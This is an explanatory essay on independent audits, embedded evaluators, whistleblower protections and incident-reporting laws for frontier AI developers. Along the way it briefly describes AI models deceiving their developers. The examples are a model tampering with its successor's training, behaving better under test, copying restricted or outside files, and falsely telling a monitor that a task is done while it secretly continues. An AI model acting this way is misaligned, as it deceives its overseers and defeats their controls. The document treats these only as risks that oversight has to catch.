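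To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard contract terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a firm's accreditation, much as the US audit regulator created after the Enron scandal can bar accountants from auditing listed companies. The hardest question is who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but their main recommendations leave the choice open.

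### What Anthropic's reviewers may see and say

Anthropic's safety policy provides for two outside checks, a roughly yearly procedural review and an external review of Risk Reports. The procedural review covers only procedure, so the reviewer could establish that the Risk Report came out on time and reached the board, but would not assess whether its argument was sound. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result of the procedural review, and its detailed rules on conflicts of interest are for the external review.

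Under these rules, neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. The policy also rules out teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This last condition is difficult to meet for groups that specialise in testing frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them.

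Anthropic gives reviewers the Risk Report with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must not disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

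The reviews that METR published in autumn 2026 had tighter terms. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact their review or veto its publication. A veto might have kept the public from learning that the review existed. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They described their work as relatively lightweight because they had relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

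METR's two November publications rested on much deeper access and produced a disagreement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

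Readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold, although nothing in it was false. Only someone with both versions could point this out, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders confidential access.

Anthropic could redact these publications too, though METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its assessment of AI research at the company, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR published its overall conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't examine, and must decide how far to trust METR.

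### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do its worst damage inside the company months earlier, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an incident that testing the final version could not have caught.

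In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies endorsed embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also asked that no AI company own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

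Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess. Accenture's position is awkward under the forum's wider test, because in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers.

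OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds some training data, for example, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions do not cover that data.

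Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Apollo's access has a defined scope. An employee who hears something worrying at lunch can look into it that afternoon, but an assessor with limited access must first ask for permission, which alerts the people concerned.

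Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators embedded in a company may achieve little if they have too few resources or the company ignores their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "our monitor covers every internal agent" suits this approach better than "we take monitoring seriously" because a single unmonitored agent would disprove it.

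### Audit duties in law and in proposals

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in its assessments of a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

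Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to or safer than one already assessed, and for a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. This commitment covers only model tests, so a signatory can meet it without letting outsiders examine how the company makes decisions.

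Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for more regulation than the company currently faces. It proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one, The Decoder reported.

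In November Amodei included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposal, government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a set procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei argued that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because one company that doesn't regulate itself is enough to endanger the public.

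A power to block releases matters because mandatory tests can otherwise end in a report that nobody has to act on. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found this weakness in another proposed federal framework. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If the agency missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute also questioned whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors, arguing that a government team could cover roughly five frontier companies faster and more independently.

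### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

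The safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that plants chose and paid their auditors, and that an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. Some auditors evidently took no readings. The regulator considered the audit reports useless and hardly looked at them.

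The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a treatment that changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, roughly $900, while plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
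- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty in both groups, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of comparison plants. There, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them only just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system made such false readings about 80 per cent less likely.

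Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same season, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The treatment therefore did not work solely by attracting more honest firms. The new incentives also changed how auditors behaved.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. They faced the greatest risk once the regulator had reliable reports, because it reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or disconnection from the electricity supply, for plants far above the limit.

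The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus helped. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

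### Which of these features AI audits have

| Feature | Gujarat trial | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The company chooses; for reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, its trust must approve |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | No common fund; METR assessed Mythos 5.1 unpaid |
| Re-checks of the auditor's work | 20 per cent of readings, unannounced | None as a routine |
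| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation only |
| Who gets the findings | The regulator and the plant | The company, and usually the public after redactions |
| Consequence of a bad result | Fines, closure or loss of power supply | Mostly up to the company |

Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission for the next assessment. METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests before signing off the final text. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misused this opportunity, and in November METR disagreed with the company in public. Still, a system is safer if an evaluator's candour does not depend on the goodwill of the company under review. The rating and assignment scheme that Anthropic proposed in June would come closest to Gujarat's random assignment, but it has not been put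 into practice.

Re-checks would be the easiest feature to copy for model tests. A second organisation could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores. Judgements about overall risk are harder to repeat, because two careful experts can read the same evidence differently. For these, a company could give the same confidential report to two reviewers who work separately, and publish both conclusions. If the conclusions differed, readers would at least learn that the question was open.

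The fall in factory emissions in Gujarat depended on a regulator that was willing to punish polluters. An honest audit of an AI company might still lead to changes without such a regulator, because customers, insurers and employees can react to the findings. But unless a law gives someone the power to act on those findings, a developer whose risk is far above an acceptable level has less to fear than a badly polluting factory in Gujarat had.

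### Secrecy, scarce experts and false assurance

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or lose them to hackers. The risk is real because each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods is another target. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. Auditors can also often answer a question without removing any material from the company. Gomez and colleagues describe arrangements such as a secure room for reading the most sensitive files and access that expires after a set time.

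These measures protect information from leaks, but they do not settle how much the auditor may tell the public. Anthropic's redactions in November may all have been justified, but they left readers with a verdict and little of the evidence for it. The auditor can partly remedy this by saying whether the redactions were reasonable, as Anthropic asks its external reviewers to do under its policy. A regulator with access to the full text could check the redacted material.

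Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and AI companies employ many of them. Independence rules make the shortage worse, because a cooling-off period excludes the people who know a company's systems best. Audit firms can pool specialists, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller firms work as subcontractors. Thousands of security and financial auditors already have the skills to check whether access controls work, whether logs are complete or whether the right person signed a decision, which eases the shortage by letting the few experts concentrate on the models.

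The most serious objection to audits is that they can make people feel safer than they are. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had recently inspected at least two of its factories against a retailers' code on working conditions, but those inspections did not cover whether the building was sound. Likewise, a customer who hears that an AI company has passed its yearly independent review might assume that its models are safe, even if the reviewer checked only whether staff followed procedure.

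Assurance levels are meant to prevent this misunderstanding by requiring auditors to state how much they saw and how much they relied on the company's word. They will help only if readers learn what the levels mean, and companies have an incentive to advertise that they were audited without mentioning the level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone to audit the auditors too. The Gujarat regulator had for years had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but it had no routine way of identifying them until the colleges repeated the readings.

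## How staff report problems and near misses

The people who do a company's work see nearly all of it, including the parts that auditors don't sample. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The crew told United, but no system existed for sharing the warning with other airlines. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

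The United crew had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses usually outnumber accidents, so an organisation that hears about them can find a hazard sooner. Suppose a misunderstanding causes a crash 1 per cent of the time, and crews report one in ten of the harmless cases. Each misunderstanding then has a 9.9 per cent chance of producing a report. The chance that a report comes before the first crash is 9.9/(9.9 + 1), or about 91 per cent, so even patchy reporting would usually give a warning in time if somebody acted on it.

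An AI company has a near miss when, for example, an agent tries to copy a restricted file and fails only because a server happens to be down. Logs may record the failed attempt, but perhaps only the engineer on duty knows that it would have succeeded if the server had been running.

### Why people stay silent

Someone who reports a near miss often has to admit a mistake or accuse a colleague. At AI companies, speaking up has also put large sums of money at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality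 agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and the dangers they feared were not illegal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may still keep quiet.

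AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal channels therefore need their own protections, although the figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, since most people raise a problem with their employer first.

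### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, and NASA agreed to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, mostly with FAA funding.

A pilot who misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace without hitting anything can report it to NASA on a paper or online form. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard can also report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens after someone files a report.

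NASA staff first screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, all with the reporter's name attached. The pilot's report describes neither a crime nor an accident, so it remains confidential. NASA passes urgent warnings to the FAA and others after removing identifying details.

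The pilot's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form, which an analyst can use to call the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of the report, without keeping a copy of the name or contact details. Staff also delete other details that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved, and replace airport names with "ZZZ".

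The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the pilot, but it may learn of the mistake independently, for instance from radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
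- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The pilot therefore benefits personally from reporting quickly, unless they broke the rules on purpose. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

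NASA publishes a monthly newsletter, studies of recurring problems and a searchable database of reports, but it cannot fully process every report. Linda Connell, who directed the reporting system until 2018, told the news organisation InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days. Because funding had been flat since 1997, she said, they went on to call the sender, write a summary and add the report to the database in only 20 per cent of cases.

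### The channels at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct confirmed breaches, record its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board's quarterly updates cover unconfirmed reports too, so directors could notice if executives kept dismissing the same complaint.

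The policy also limits non-disparagement clauses, in which people promise not to criticise a company. Anthropic may not use these clauses to discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns in public. It also may not forbid them to disclose that such a clause exists. The second rule matters because someone bound by a secret clause can't explain why they are silent.

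However, the channel is narrow. AIWI reviewed the first published version of the channel's detailed rules and noted that they covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An engineer who thinks the company is following its policy but the policy is too weak has no breach to report.

OpenAI's channel covers more subjects, but the company promises less. Its policy, published on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Employees and contractors can go to the compliance team directly or use an anonymous line, which lets the team ask them questions without learning who they are.

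OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The company reasonably argues that many safety disputes are disagreements between experts without wrongdoing, but a reviewer who asks only whether the right people made a decision may never find out whether it was dangerous.

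OpenAI's policy lets employees go to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI said when it published the policy that employees may not otherwise reveal trade secrets.

Google DeepMind is harder to assess. When AIWI called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it named OpenAI as the only one that had done so, and Anthropic has since followed. Google's public code of conduct offers a helpline and forbids retaliation, but it is a general document and does not specify who would handle a complaint about a skipped safety test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

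Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies mainly lack a promise of leniency, like the FAA's, for people who report their own mistakes. Both companies forbid retaliation, but neither promises leniency to an engineer who admits forgetting a test, even though that engineer is often the only person who knows. Both companies also receive the reports themselves, whereas airline pilots report to an agency that neither employs nor licenses them.

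### What California's law protects

SB 53 gives staff two levels of protection. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law by a company, whether to a government agency or to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or mislead the public about following it, so this protection now covers all its employees who report those breaches.

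A smaller group, called "covered employees", may also report a danger that breaks no law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The section of the Labor Code reproduced by FindLaw allows them to tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or the public as recipients.

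A large developer must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report or the response to it.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee, because the company holds the records of why it acted. A judge can also issue a temporary order to protect the employee during the case, and must consider whether the company's behaviour would deter other staff from reporting.

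The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the California Act. The definition of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and the courts may have to decide. The Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a covered employee who expects 49 deaths has no such risk to report. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a large developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

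SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that an employer may argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing their job, and so was not a whistleblower. It recommends that laws explicitly protect such reports.

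### An engineer finds a skipped test

Suppose an engineer checking the published test results for a model that went on sale two weeks ago notices that the date on the cyberattack scores is wrong. Someone copied the scores from an earlier version, and nobody tested the version customers are using. As far as anyone knows, the model has done no harm.

In a bad reporting channel, the engineer has to give their name and report to the executive who approved the release. The executive replies that the two versions are almost identical, which nobody has checked, and closes the case. Months later the engineer gets a poor performance review. It may have nothing to do with the report, but colleagues suspect that it does and stop reporting problems. The release software still accepts old scores, so the same mistake happens with the next model, which is better at hacking.

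In a good channel, the engineer can report anonymously to someone who had no part in the release. The recipient replies within two days and asks where the logs are. Staff run the missing test that week. If the score exceeds the company's limit, they restrict access to the model until they have added safeguards. The investigator also asks how the mistake was possible and finds that the release software does not compare version numbers. A named engineer gets two weeks to fix this, and a colleague then submits an old score to check that the software rejects it. A search of earlier releases finds two more skipped tests. The reporter learns the outcome, the board sees the case in its quarterly summary, and other teams read an account with the names removed.

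OpenAI would treat the skipped test as misconduct if skipping it was deliberate or illegal. Otherwise it would probably be an AI safety concern, with no formal investigation. The engineer who notices the wrong date can't tell which it was. Anthropic would treat it as possible noncompliance in either case, if the policy required the test. In California, any employee of a large developer could report the omission to the attorney general if the company had promised the test in its published framework, but SB 53 would not protect a contractor who found the same wrong date.

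Even a good reporting channel cannot guarantee anonymity. If only three people have access to the test logs, their manager can guess who reported a problem. A pilot who reports to NASA can be hidden among many thousands of others, but a company may have only a handful of people working on a particular risk.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered their safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure on the companies, though he did not claim it was fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.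 *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his stock.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was right about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

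David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Internal channels are poorly suited to complaints like Coxon's. Racing a competitor does not in itself breach Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. SB 53 might not have helped him either. A researcher who trains models may not be a covered employee, a warning about a whole industry may not count as "specific", and the law does not protect a post on X.

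Coxon's public posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But readers could not see the evidence inside the companies or require an answer, whereas a board or a regulator could demand documents. A company also loses an informed critic when one resigns. Public statements are most useful for disputes over strategy, which no compliance team can settle. A report of a skipped test needs to go to someone who can check the logs.

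### Proposals in Congress

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, and most existing protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if the danger falls short of a set scale of catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, and included contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version of the protections. All three were still proposals on 20 August, when they were reviewed by Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen them.

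LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If the override included SB 53's whistleblower section, employees would depend on whatever Congress put in its place.

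### Why more reports can be a good sign

The number of reports depends on how often things go wrong and on how willing staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 200 near misses a year and its staff report 5 per cent of them, or 10. Another has 80 near misses and its staff report half, or 40. The second company receives four times as many reports despite having fewer than half as many near misses. If executives received bonuses for reducing the number of reports, the easiest way to earn those bonuses would be to discourage staff from reporting.

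NASA had received more than 1.3 million reports (NASA, 2017), and Connell described record volumes. That growth could reflect more flights, more trust or more pilots seeking protection from a penalty. The reports also describe events from the reporter's point of view, as SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes, so two people may report the same event differently. Analysts can use the reports to learn how a hazard arises, but not to measure how common it is.

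The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that no new whistleblower or retaliation cases at OpenAI had become public since that summer. This could mean that staff had nothing to complain about, or that they were afraid to complain.

An audit can help separate the two explanations. Suppose auditors search a company's logs and find 20 near misses, of which staff had already reported five. Staff seem to report about a quarter of near misses, so if they filed 40 reports that year, the true number was probably around 160. This estimate assumes that auditors and staff find problems independently. But both tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

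## Which incidents must be reported to authorities and how fast

Most of what staff report stays inside the company. When an event is serious enough, the law also requires the developer to tell a public authority, usually within days, so that the authority can send help, warn others or investigate.

### From detection to notification at OpenAI

OpenAI has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises in its Frontier Governance Framework. Suppose one of its agents, while working on a customer's software, starts copying files from another company's server. OpenAI might learn of this from its automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a journalist or a regulator. Staff first assess whether the event is an AI safety incident, which the plan defines broadly, so they can start work without settling any legal question. They then judge its severity and alert the teams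 that need to know.

A response team contains the incident, for instance by stopping the agent, and investigates its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI analyses whether any law requires a report and whether it should tell anyone voluntarily. If it must report, it uses the investigation's findings to do so by the deadline. It also fixes the root cause and writes a retrospective "if needed". A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents, so an incident like this one could fall under both plans.

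OpenAI does not publish its severity levels, the time allowed for each step, or the role of the person who decides that an incident is reportable, so outsiders cannot judge whether the plan is fast enough. It also does not commit to recording its reasons when it decides against a report, which an investigator would want if that decision turned out to be wrong.

The framework describes external reporting last, but a lawyer needs to see every serious event during triage, while the facts are still incomplete. If staff followed the framework's order, spending one day on triage and four on the investigation, they could miss a 72-hour deadline before a lawyer saw the case.

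### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Each must involve a frontier model.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying them out) | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it; the risk itself must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
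| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None yet, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to those that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Deception by a model is now the only category reportable before anyone has been hurt, and it is also the hardest to apply. If a model falsely signals to its monitor that it has finished a task and secretly continues, the developer has to decide whether this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and careful experts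 could disagree about the answer.

The same Act contains a second, wider definition in its whistleblower provisions. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* covers all foundation models, regardless of the computing power used to train them, and includes a theft of weights that damages property. An employee who handles the risk of such thefts may therefore qualify for special protection, although the company need not report the theft itself.

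A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Amending the report later is optional.

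The office must review every report from a developer. The office or the attorney general may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The Act exempts the reports from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them. The public gets a yearly report that combines the incidents and omits names. The Act does not provide for warning other developers, so a company could repeat a failure that a competitor had already reported, as TWA's crew did in 1974.

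### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set the same limit. Both states require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours. A New York developer that has already told the police must still report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

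The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Senate joined these two starting points with "or" and did not specify which takes priority. The earlier one is the more sensible reading, because otherwise a developer could delay the deadline by delaying its determination.

A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose a developer finds one of its agents running out of control inside a hospital's network on 1 March 2027. On 10 March the hospital reports that a patient was injured when equipment failed, and the logs contain evidence that the agent was responsible. On 25 March an investigation confirms it. New York's deadline would expire on 13 March. California's would expire on 25 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when the hospital reported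 the injury, or on 9 April if it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

New York also keeps the reports out of public records. Its office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The first yearly summary is due in 2028 and can include recommendations for changing the law. The office may also write rules that require information after an incident, which could fill one of the gaps in California's system. All frontier developers must report, but the Act's penalties for not reporting apply only to large ones.

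Illinois lawmakers also chose deadlines of 72 hours and 24 hours, Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reported before the governor signed the bill. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, but the law firm Davis Polk noted after New York's amendment that no such standard existed.

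### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
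- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with particular uses, then added rules for general-purpose models without adapting it. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition fits cyberattacks badly because it refers to harm to "property", which appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

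The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is probably shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach may still be spreading and an early warning can limit it.

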